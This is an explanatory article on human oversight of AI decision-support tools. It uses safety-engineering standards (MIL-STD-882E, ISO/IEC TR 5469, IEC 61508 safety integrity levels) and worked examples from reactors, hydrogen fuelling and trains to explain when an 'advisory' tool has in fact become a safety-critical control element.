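# Human oversight of AI decision support, and why safety should not depend on advisory tools

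## What it means to have a human in control of an AI-assisted decision

Decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, score, alert or recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Hospitals use it to flag suspicious scans, courts to score the risk that a defendant will offend again, insurers to sort claims, and armed forces to propose targets. Operators of chemical plants and power grids use it to anticipate problems. The usual assurance in all these settings is that a human remains in control, but that can mean several things, some of which offer little protection when the software is wrong.

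Two chemical plants might use the same program, which forecasts a reactor's temperature ten minutes ahead and displays a warning when the forecast is too high. At the first plant, operators use it to run the process more smoothly. The reactor also has a separate thermometer that, at a fixed temperature, triggers an alarm and opens a valve to flood the vessel with coolant. This equipment takes no input from the program, so operators can ignore the forecast. The second plant has no automatic valve, and its managers disconnected the old temperature alarm because it rang too often. They tell operators to open the coolant valve by hand whenever the program displays a warning. At both plants, a human decides what to do about a warning. But if the program misses a rise in temperature, the first plant loses a batch, while the second may lose the reactor because its operators rely on the warning to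 know when to open the valve.

At the first plant the program is an *advisory tool*, a decision-support tool that cannot act on the world itself and whose failure leaves every safety function working. At the second it has become a *control element*, which is any part of a system, software or human, whose output changes the controlled process or without which the process is not safe. Engineers have formal schemes for classifying software this way, and they also use three related terms. A *safety function* is an action that brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified danger arises. Flooding the overheating reactor with coolant is one example. A *demand* is an event that calls for a safety function, such as when a pump sticks and the reactor begins to overheat. The *safety-critical path* is the chain of steps from sensing a danger to removing it, all of which must work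 to avoid harm. At the second plant it runs from the thermometer through the program and its screen to the operator's hand on the valve. Demands are rare in a well-run plant, so the second plant could operate for years before anyone noticed that the program had become part of that path.

### Gates and switches

People commonly describe a human's role in an AI-assisted decision as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose defining the terms by the human's causal role instead. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the human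 can step in to prevent, change or override them. In practice, one can test this by removing the person and seeing whether the process still produces a decision. If it does, the person was at most on the loop.

The test settles some cases that look doubtful. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even when it has become routine, because nothing takes effect until someone signs. A supervisor who watches a screen and lets everything pass, with no duty to confirm, is on the loop. Her watching doesn't change the outputs she lets through, but she could have stopped a faulty one.

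Whether a human is in the loop has to be judged for each decision, not for the machine as a whole. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence the emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

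In the second plant, coolant flows only if the operator opens the valve, so she is a gate for that action. But when the program gives no warning, the plant carries on by default as if there were no danger. She could catch a missed warning only if she had some other way of knowing the temperature, and the managers have disconnected the alarm that told her. A report that this plant keeps a human in the loop would be true of the valve, but it would leave out the failure most likely to hurt someone, which is the program missing a dangerous temperature.

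Human control also depends on timing. Someone who reviews a batch of decisions before their release can still stop any of them, whereas a weekly audit of decisions already in force can only improve later ones. A live switch helps only if the user has time to reach it. According to the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, a user who monitors a critical function separately from other work can respond to a malfunction within a second. A user busy with another task takes several seconds, during which the system can fail.

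### Where the levels of automation cross the line

Engineers have graded the division of labour between people and computers since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied the idea to automation in general. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers a set of options, a shortlist and a single suggestion respectively, and the person still has to act. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and informs the person less and less reliably, and at level 10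 it acts without involving the person.

Baum and Laux argue that the step from 5 to 6 on this scale is a change of kind, because an approval requirement blocks the action until a person agrees, while a veto window lets it go ahead unless a person objects in time. Suppose the reactor program proposes to cut the feed of raw material, and the operator has just left the room. A screen with an "approve" button might look almost the same as one with a "cancel" button and a sixty-second countdown, but the feed stays as it was in the first case and drops in the second.

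Which design is safer depends on which mistake does more harm when nobody is watching. For an overheating reactor, missing a necessary cut in the feed is much worse than making a needless one, which favours the veto window. If a fraud score is about to stop a family's benefit payment, waiting for a person is the better default.

In their 2000 model, Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each to a different level. The claim that a tool "only recommends" describes only how far the last function is automated. The analysis can still be almost completely automated, as it is at the second plant.

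### Oversight is more than a position

"Gate" and "switch" describe a person's causal position, and a person can perform either role badly. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without judgment, and who is therefore in the loop but oversees nothing. A prepared observer with the power to intervene may protect people better, even though the system runs without her. From here on, *human oversight* means the work of people who are prepared, informed and empowered to notice an AI system's errors and prevent the harm those errors would cause.

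Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "oversight" for people on the loop, because in their view someone who is a working part of a process is not supervising it in that role. This follows from their definition, not from any measurement, and they accept that one person may hold both roles. They also worry that a person who has to act for the process to run may lose the distance needed to judge it, and this practical concern matters more than the label. One remedy they suggest is a second, independent overseer further up the organisation.

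*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of human oversight. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan with the tool's help and decides on treatment. Above them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues warn that a poorly designed structure creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

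### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Diplomats and campaigners had met the same difficulty when they debated autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) recount in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 began circulating papers in 2013 that called for international law to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Article 36 argued that machines should not apply force without any human control, and that not every kind of human control is good enough. On the second point, Abbink and colleagues quote Roff and Moyes, who wrote in 2016 that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise substantive control.

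Armed forces could already show that a human operator was involved somewhere in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose a standard because the operator often has little information and little time, and people tend to accept passively what an automated system presents.

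Many states that had not welcomed the call for a ban did welcome the phrase. It allowed for some autonomous functions, non-specialists could understand it, and governments could use it without returning to the old dispute over how to define autonomy. But it did not make clear what they had agreed to. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, held that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought it was enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure before deploying the weapon.

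### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what "meaningful human control" means. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see strong reasons to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, because the mechanism behind their behaviour does not respond to those reasons. A brainwashed person's mechanism may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the machines, interfaces and other people through which someone acts, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

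Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the test from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. A system can therefore give correct answers and still fail the test. Their example is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. The wolves in the training pictures mostly stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

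Tracking is an unusual notion of control for an engineer, because classic control theory looks at the causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as how far the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how, without any bad intent, there may be no one who understands both. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

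Both conditions also apply in medicine, and *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision support, discusses them there. In the head-scan example, the clinicians' reasons are to find acute bleeding quickly and to spare healthy patients needless procedures. Suppose that most of the training scans with bleeding came from the emergency department's scanner, and that the model learned the look of that scanner's images. It would do well in tests on the same mix of scans. But it would give a low score to a ward patient with bleeding who was scanned on a different machine, because it relied on the look of the scanner's images, much as the classifier relied on snow.

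The condition applies to people and software together, so whether the hospital's decision tracks the bleeding depends on more than the tool. If a radiologist reads every scan before she sees the score, her reading still depends on what is in the patient's head, and the decision can be right even when the tool is wrong. If low-scoring scans drop to the bottom of a queue that nobody reaches until morning, the hospital's decision has the same fault as the tool. The hospital could also use the tool only on images from the scanner that suits it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that automated vehicles that cannot safely deal with cyclists could have their own lanes.

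To meet the tracing condition, the hospital needs someone who both knows about the scanner problem and accepts accountability for the tool's use on the wards. An engineer at the supplier may know about the problem but assume that radiologists check everything. The radiologist may accept accountability but believe that the supplier tested the tool on every scanner. If only these two people are involved, the hospital does not meet the condition.

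The account's proponents acknowledge its limits. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, so a system can be under human control in this sense without being good or safe. The conditions also don't specify how much responsiveness is enough or whose reasons count, both of which depend on the setting. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that lawyers still dispute the concept. For someone judging a review procedure, the two conditions work better as questions to ask about it than as a standard for it to pass.

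### Why presence and a click are not enough

A person can be present and able to influence minor parts of a process but not the decisive part. A person can also be able to influence the decisive part but have too little information to know when to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the case of someone who has enough influence and information but cannot respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudges what the system can do. Having a human present therefore does not by itself guarantee either tracking or tracing.

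Clicking "approve" does not by itself put a human in control either. If a benefits officer would have clicked even had the recommendation been wrong, she is responding to the arrival of a recommendation and not to anything about the claimant, so her click fails the tracking test. Her name in the log identifies who clicked, but that is not enough for tracing, because it is no evidence that she understood the tool's limits or had any chance to learn them. The system might still be under meaningful control through other people, such as the designers or the managers who set its rules, but her click would have contributed nothing to that control.

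Conscientious people end up clicking like this too. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence, or to miss what the automation did not flag. For example, an insurance clerk might refuse a claim because of a low score, even with a doctor's letter supporting the claim open in front of her. Experiments have measured the effect in several fields. A good tool can make this worse. The FAA standard cautions that constantly high reliability may lead users to monitor automation less vigilantly. A manager who sees an unbroken run of approvals therefore can't tell from that alone whether the tool made no mistakes or the reviewers stopped looking for them.

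## How to tell whether a tool advises or controls

The word "advisory" in a product's manual describes how the supplier expects people to use the tool. It doesn't establish whether the tool only advises in a particular plant or hospital, because the same program may be a convenience in one place and part of the protection in another, as with the two reactors. Three questions about failure settle this. The first step is to pick one danger, such as a gas leak or an overdose, and consider only the tool's part in that danger. A hospital's bed-planning software, for example, may have no bearing on drug errors but a large bearing on how long a stroke patient waits. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference briefing on the US military standard of that name, gives the same order of work, which is to start from an identified hazard and then determine how much control the software has over it.

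Software that sends its own commands to a valve, a brake or a payment system is a control element. The questions are needed only for tools that just display their output on a screen.

### Three questions about failure

1. What happens if the tool goes silent?
2. What happens if the tool is confidently wrong?
3. Is there time, and a separate source of information, for someone to notice?

One test of whether a tool advises or controls is who or what would respond if danger arose while the tool was failing, and what would prompt the response. The failure might be a blank screen, which staff usually notice and can work around by using another method, or a frozen screen that still shows an hour-old reading, which they may not notice. For example, a ward might install software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If nurses still measure every patient's temperature, pulse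 and blood pressure every four hours and call a doctor when a reading crosses a fixed limit, the ward loses only some early warnings when the server fails. If the ward cut those rounds to two a day because it relied on the software, the same failure could leave someone to deteriorate overnight. A rule that work must stop whenever the tool is down also suggests that safety depends on the tool, since few managers would write such a rule for a tool that only saves money.

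A tool that does no harm when it gives no output may still do harm when it gives a wrong one. If a hospital's dose calculator stops working, the pharmacist works out the dose by hand, but if it displays ten times the correct dose with no indication of uncertainty, the pharmacist may dispense it. An assessor therefore has to trace the effects of wrong outputs as well as missing ones. These include false alarms as well as missed hazards, since a missed gas leak can kill, but a false alarm can also do harm if it leads an operator to cut the power to a building full of people. The assessor should assume that the person believes the output, which is pessimistic but prudent given automation bias. If safety depends on the operator doubting a wrong output, that doubt is part of the safety-critical path, and someone has to make sure it arises.

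Catching a tool's error takes time and a separate source of information. The person has to notice the error, decide what to do and act between the appearance of the wrong output and the last moment when action still helps. A separate source is one that would still be right when the tool is wrong, such as an independent thermometer, a paper file or the patient's own account. A second screen that draws on the same sensor does not qualify. Someone also has to consult the source in time. A claimant's bank statements could show that a fraud score is mistaken, but they protect the claimant only if an officer opens them before the payment stops.

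A tool is advisory if every safety function still works when the tool gives no output and when it gives a confident wrong answer. If preventing harm depends on a person catching the failure, the tool can still count as advisory, provided that person has enough time to check and a source of information separate from the tool. That person is then performing a safety function independently of the tool, and the organisation has to staff and test the check like any other protection. If either the time or the separate source is missing, the tool is a control element.

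The people who use the tool are the best source for these answers, because they often use it differently from how the manual describes. A night-shift operator, for example, can say what she would look at if the screen went dark. The law has its own tests of how much a score influences decisions about people, and a tool that passes the three questions can still fall under them.

### The control categories of MIL-STD-882E

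Engineers who build weapons and military vehicles already classify software along these lines. *MIL-STD-882E*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, is its standard for system safety. For most equipment, engineers using the standard assess risk by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The drafters considered this inadequate for software. Most software is specific to one application, so there is no failure history from which to estimate a probability. They therefore combined severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, which they divided into five categories:

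1. *Autonomous* software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and no person or device can reliably detect a fault and intervene before an accident.
2. *Semi-autonomous* software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a fault and intervene. This category also includes software that displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action to deal with a hazard.
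3. *Redundant fault tolerant* software issues commands that a person or another device has to complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases, redundant and independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition.
4. *Influential* software generates safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid an accident.
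5. Software with *no safety impact* neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant or time-sensitive information.

The display in category 2 matters most for anyone judging an advisory tool. It is grouped with software that operates machinery because a fault or delay in the software "will allow, or fail to prevent" the accident. Most organisations would describe it as decision support with a human in the loop, since a person reads it and acts. But the operator's response is fixed in advance, so she uses very little judgment. The second reactor's program is a display of this kind.

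The definition includes the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Literally, this means that the operator has no time to spare and may have too little. The rest of the sentence suggests that the intended meaning was that she has enough time. If she does not, the arrangement has no working safeguard, however it is classified.

Most suppliers would want to place an advisory tool in category 4, which has a strict condition. If an operator has to heed the tool's warning to avert an accident, the software is more than influential, however tentatively the warning is worded. Software that provides information for critical decisions can go into category 3, but only if several independent mechanisms detect and display each hazardous condition. This requirement is stricter than the question about a separate source, because one alternative reading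 that an operator might happen to look at would not be enough.

The standard has four levels of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do reversible but significant environmental damage or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost someone one or more working days or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible ones do less than that. Engineers combine the severity with the control category to find a *software criticality index*, which determines how thoroughly they must check the software:

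| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have established that the software has no safety role. The index measures how much checking the software needs, and the standard warns against reading it as a measure of risk.

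If a failure could kill someone, a display that demands immediate action gets index 1, the same as fully autonomous software, even though a human has to take the action. Influential software gets index 3 for the same accident, so even a truly advisory tool needs in-depth testing and an analysis of its requirements and architecture. There is some tension in the text, because elsewhere it reserves the term "safety-related", which appears in the definition of category 4, for marginal and negligible accidents. But the matrix includes influential software with catastrophic consequences, so the combination was evidently expected to occur.

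If a project does not complete the checks required at index 1, the engineers have to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. An organisation outside the military could borrow this rule, because it makes a named person responsible for the decision to treat a tool as harmless.

No successor to 882E appears to have come out. The most current edition in the GlobalSpec catalogue of standards is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is 882E with an amendment called Change 1. *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon slide presentation by DeLuca and Vega (2024), links that amendment to a plan to reduce harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a revision, to be called 882F, or propose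 replacing the standard with a civilian one. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E.

### Where the AI sits in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Analysing code is the most demanding check in 882E, and it is less informative for a neural network than for conventional software. Much of a network's behaviour depends on parameters that a training algorithm derived from data, and these are often too complex for anyone to understand or verify. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, addresses this problem. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its subject is functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems and other risk-reduction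 measures working correctly. Its example of a classification scheme has six usage levels, which depend on where the AI is in relation to those systems:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-relevant system while it runs | Possible |
| A2 | In the safety-relevant system while it runs, for example in diagnostics | Not possible |
| B1 | Only in the development of the system | Possible in the function that developers build with it |
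| B2 | Only in the development of the system | Not possible |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Not part of the definition |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Not part of the definition |

At A1, for example, a neural network might decide by itself when to trip an emergency stop. At A2, it might look for signs of wear in the stop's circuits and report them to a technician. According to TR 5469, the assessment at A2 can change with the role of the diagnosis, which may be essential to safety or one minor contribution among many. So under this scheme too, a tool that makes no automated decisions is not necessarily advisory.

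Levels C and D are easy to confuse. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. It also includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A forecasting tool with no connection to the emergency stop can still be at level C, because operators who follow its forecasts may run the process closer to the limit, or further from it, than they otherwise would. A tool is at level D only if it has no effect on the safety function, which requires deliberately separating the two.

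A second axis sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are enough only with additional requirements and methods. For Class III, no known methods are adequate. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

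Usage level and class determine what developers have to do. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs additional requirements, and for Class III, according to the report, no suitable set of requirements was known when it was published. At level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for all three classes. Level D also allows models that keep learning in use, while the other levels allow only models trained beforehand. Suppliers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D, and a buyer has good reason to ask how the supplier achieved the separation.

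TR 5469 also says that adding a human supervisor may not always help. In its example, an automated car slows down on black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car slowed, and takes over. She has time and full authority to intervene, but her separate source of information, the view through the windscreen, is worse than the car's. A reviewer who can overrule a tool needs information good enough to show when the tool is right as well as when it is wrong.

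The technical report offers guidance, while its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to be a technical specification with requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Developers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples and was still a committee draft in spring 2026. The voting and comment period closed on 11 April, according to the project's ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until publication, a contract that requires compliance with TS 22440 refers to a text that may change.

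The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has levels in its guidance on machine learning, but like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, they describe who does what. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the person and the AI work as a team, and level 3 is advanced automation. Level 1 could include a program that suggests a diversion airport to pilots who have their own charts and weather reports. It could also include a collision warning for a crew with no other means of detecting the other aircraft. Under TR 5469, the airport program might be at level C or D, while the warning would be somewhere in A. EASA considers the criticality of the application separately, so you can't tell from its level alone whether safety depends on the tool.

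### One gas-leak tool in three places

Whether a tool advises or controls depends heavily on its setting, as a recent design for hydrogen-powered ships shows. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a tool for use while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen from the shore. Hydrogen has no colour or smell and burns at concentrations from 4 to 75 per cent in air, so a leak in a closed room on board is dangerous and hard to notice. Existing sensors show only the current concentration. The tool estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread and how certain each forecast is. In tests on experimental releases in an open-ended channel, its estimates of the leak rate were off by 0.052 grams per second on average. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it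 doesn't affect whether the tool advises or controls, because even a very accurate tool is a control element if nothing else would reveal the leak.

In the first case, the port uses such a tool only as a planning dashboard. Engineers run simulated leaks through it to decide where to improve ventilation and which joints to inspect more often. If the tool stops producing forecasts, the plan is late. If it gives a wrong forecast with high confidence, they may inspect the wrong joints, but the ship's gas detectors and automatic shutdown still respond when another joint leaks. The engineers also have weeks to compare the forecasts with maintenance records. Under 882E, the tool is category 4, influential software. Under TR 5469, level C seems right because the choice of joints affects how often leaks occur, and therefore how often the shutdown has to work. Level D would be easier to justify for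 a dashboard that only helped to schedule deliveries.

The tool is close to what Flehmig and colleagues propose when it serves as an alert alongside independent detectors. Control room operators see the forecast and can take preventive measures early. A separate emergency shutdown, run by a conventional logic controller, closes the valves and stops the pumps when the gas reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn. If the tool stops producing forecasts, the operators lose their early warning, but the shutdown still works. If it wrongly forecasts that a leak will be harmless, the operators wait, and the shutdown interrupts the fuelling at some cost. If it wrongly forecasts that a leak will be dangerous, they stop the fuelling unnecessarily. No operator has to act to prevent an explosion, so the software fits category 4 and the tool is advisory.

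Flehmig and colleagues assign this design to level D because the AI is independent of the shutdown. But they want operators to act early to avoid shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is a tool that changes the number of demands on a safety system. Their safety argument would still hold at level C, since the AI does not control the shutdown. But they would lose the exemption from additional requirements and the permission to let the model learn in use. The tool and the shutdown can also share sensors, so a single faulty sensor could give both of them wrong readings. The separation measures deal with that risk.

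Now suppose the port relies on the tool as its only alert. Perhaps the shutdown tripped too often and someone disabled it because operators now get a warning well before there is any danger. Operators are told to close the supply valve as soon as the tool raises an alarm. If the tool goes silent or misses a leak, gas builds up and nothing else responds. Raw sensor readings may still be available on another screen, but nobody is assigned to watch them. Flehmig and colleagues note that a leak develops over seconds and that operators have only minutes to decide. Because there is too little time and nobody uses a separate source, the tool is a control element.

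Under 882E this is the display in category 2, and since an explosion could kill someone, the index is 1. When the tool was an alert beside the detectors, the index for the same accident was 3, although its code has not changed. Under TR 5469 the tool has moved to level A, but which part of level A is arguable. It is A2 if the safety function is closing the valve, because a person still decides that, and A1 if the safety function is raising the alarm, because the AI decides that automatically. The port would have a problem even with a conventional alarm, because 882E ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness, and warning devices come fourth of five, behind design changes and engineered features that interrupt an accident. Warning devices are for cases where those better measures are not feasible or not enough, and this port had a working shutdown.

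The port could reach this arrangement in small steps, each with a plausible reason, and the supplier might never hear of it. Taking the detectors out for an afternoon of calibration temporarily has the same effect. The three questions therefore need to be asked again whenever something around the tool changes, even if the tool does not. 882E has a similar rule that engineers should re-evaluate the control category of older software when it becomes part of a larger system.

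### Two systems in a train cab

A train may have two systems that deal with speed. A *driver advisory system* suggests when to accelerate, hold a speed or coast, so that the train arrives on time and uses less energy. *Automatic train protection* applies the brakes if the train exceeds the permitted speed.

If the energy-saving advisory system goes blank, the driver works from the signals, the speed signs and her knowledge of the route, and the train uses more electricity. If the system suggests 120 km/h where the limit is 80, she can see from the signs that it is wrong. If she follows the suggestion anyway, the protection system brakes the train. The system is therefore advisory. It is less clearly so on a line without automatic protection, where only the driver's attention to signs and signals can prevent a wrong suggestion from causing a derailment. She may well have the time and information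 to catch the error, but the railway's safety now depends on her doing so. Its operators should be concerned if drivers begin to read the speed limit off the energy-saving display.

The protection system fails differently. Engineers normally design it to stop the train when it detects a fault or loses power, so silence is a nuisance but seldom a danger. A confident error is more dangerous. If the equipment has 120 km/h on record for a curve with a limit of 80, it will not brake a train travelling at 120. On a conventional line, the driver might still notice the speed sign. On many high-speed lines, trains travel too fast for drivers to rely on lineside signals, so the same equipment shows the permitted speed on a display in the cab. The driver then has no separate source for the limit, and she will take the curve at 120 because the display shows that speed as permitted and the train does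 not brake.

Railways can also connect the speed suggestions directly to the motors and brakes, so that the train follows them without the driver. The calculation may be the same as before, but its output now changes the train's speed, so the software has become a control element. With automatic protection still in place as an independent safeguard, the software would fall into category 2 of 882E. Its index would be 1 because a derailment can kill.

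## Why safety should not depend on an advisory tool

An advisory tool can be accurate and well liked and still be too unreliable to protect lives. Protection against a serious accident often has to work hundreds of times for each time it fails, and a prediction followed by a human response rarely comes close to that. Safety engineers have a standard way to calculate whether a safeguard is reliable enough, and it applies to forecasting programs as well as valves.

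### A budget for failure

Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once in 10 years on average, and the vessel bursts unless something stops the rise. The plant's owners will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. There will be about 500 rises in that time, so the protection may fail on at most one of them. The chance that protection fails when it is needed is its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), which here must be no more than 1 in 500, or 0.002. Engineers also quote the inverse, the *risk reduction factor*, which here must be at least 500.

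IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sorts such requirements into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). IEC 61511 applies the same scheme to process industries such as chemicals and oil. For protection that faces a demand no more than about once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
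| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel needs protection at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cautions that even when a SIL is quoted for one component, the buyer must still show that the whole function achieves the level it needs.

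Now suppose the only protection is an AI tool that watches the pressure and alerts an operator, who then opens a relief valve. The tool misses 1% of dangerous rises, and the operator fails to act on 10% of alerts. The vessel is safe only if both work, which happens on 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of demands. The other 10.9% lead to an accident about every 92 years, more than 50 times as often as the owners can tolerate.

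The obvious remedy is a better tool, but it achieves almost nothing:

| Tool misses | Operator fails to act | Chain fails on | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 92 years |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 100 years |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 500 years |
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1,000 years |
| *Requirement* | | *0.2%* | *5,000 years* |

A perfect tool would add only eight years to the expected time between accidents, because the operator could still make mistakes. A much better operator would help more, but even with a perfect tool, accidents would still be five times too frequent. The actual tool would also be inadequate without her, because its 1% miss rate is five times the total allowed failure rate.

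These figures are generous because they assume that the sensor, the screen and the valve never fail. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014) adds up the failure probabilities of all the parts in a chain, which is a close approximation when they are small. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculated that the equipment alone contributes 0.045 to an alarm's PFD if it is ordinary control equipment, and 0.024 if it is built to a SIL. An alarm on either could not reach SIL 2 even if the operator never made a mistake.

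A separate automatic shutdown with a PFD of 0.002 would meet the requirement by itself. Even without the tool, the owners could expect no more than one accident in 5,000 years. While the tool works, it and the operator might deal with most pressure rises before the shutdown has to act, which would make accidents rarer still.

The tool can also increase the demands on the shutdown, as in usage level C of TR 5469. If operators trust its forecasts and run the vessel closer to its limit, so that dangerous rises come every two years, the same shutdown allows an accident every 1,000 years. HSE expects designers to account for this in any control system whose failures could place more demands on the protection.

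### How much credit an operator's response earns

According to HSE, an operator who has to act is part of the safety system, and engineers typically assume, as in the example, that the operator of a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action 1 time in 10 when it is needed. A rate of 1 in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with regular review, but nothing better. An alarm that relies on a human response therefore counts as about a tenfold reduction in risk.

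If a company claims that an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of 10, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classifies the alarm as a safety instrumented system, to which IEC 61511 applies. *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, likewise requires the function to meet SIL 1 or higher and counts the operator's action as part of it. A manager who claims that a tool's alerts and the operator's response reduce risk by a factor of 50 is therefore treating the tool, the screen and the operator as parts of a safety system, and needs evidence for all three.

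Even when a company claims that a function reduces risk by a factor of ten or less, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for a clear specification, periodic testing and control of software changes. It also calls for companies to keep control and safety functions independent wherever reasonably practicable.

The tenfold figure is a convention that not all companies follow. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give alarms no credit, while others allow a hundredfold reduction. The evidence behind individual claims is often weak. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports that an engineer at HSE's laboratory assessed such claims from the petrochemical industry and found that companies tended to be optimistic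 about human reliability, took error rates from settings unlike their own, and rarely analysed what the operator's task involved.

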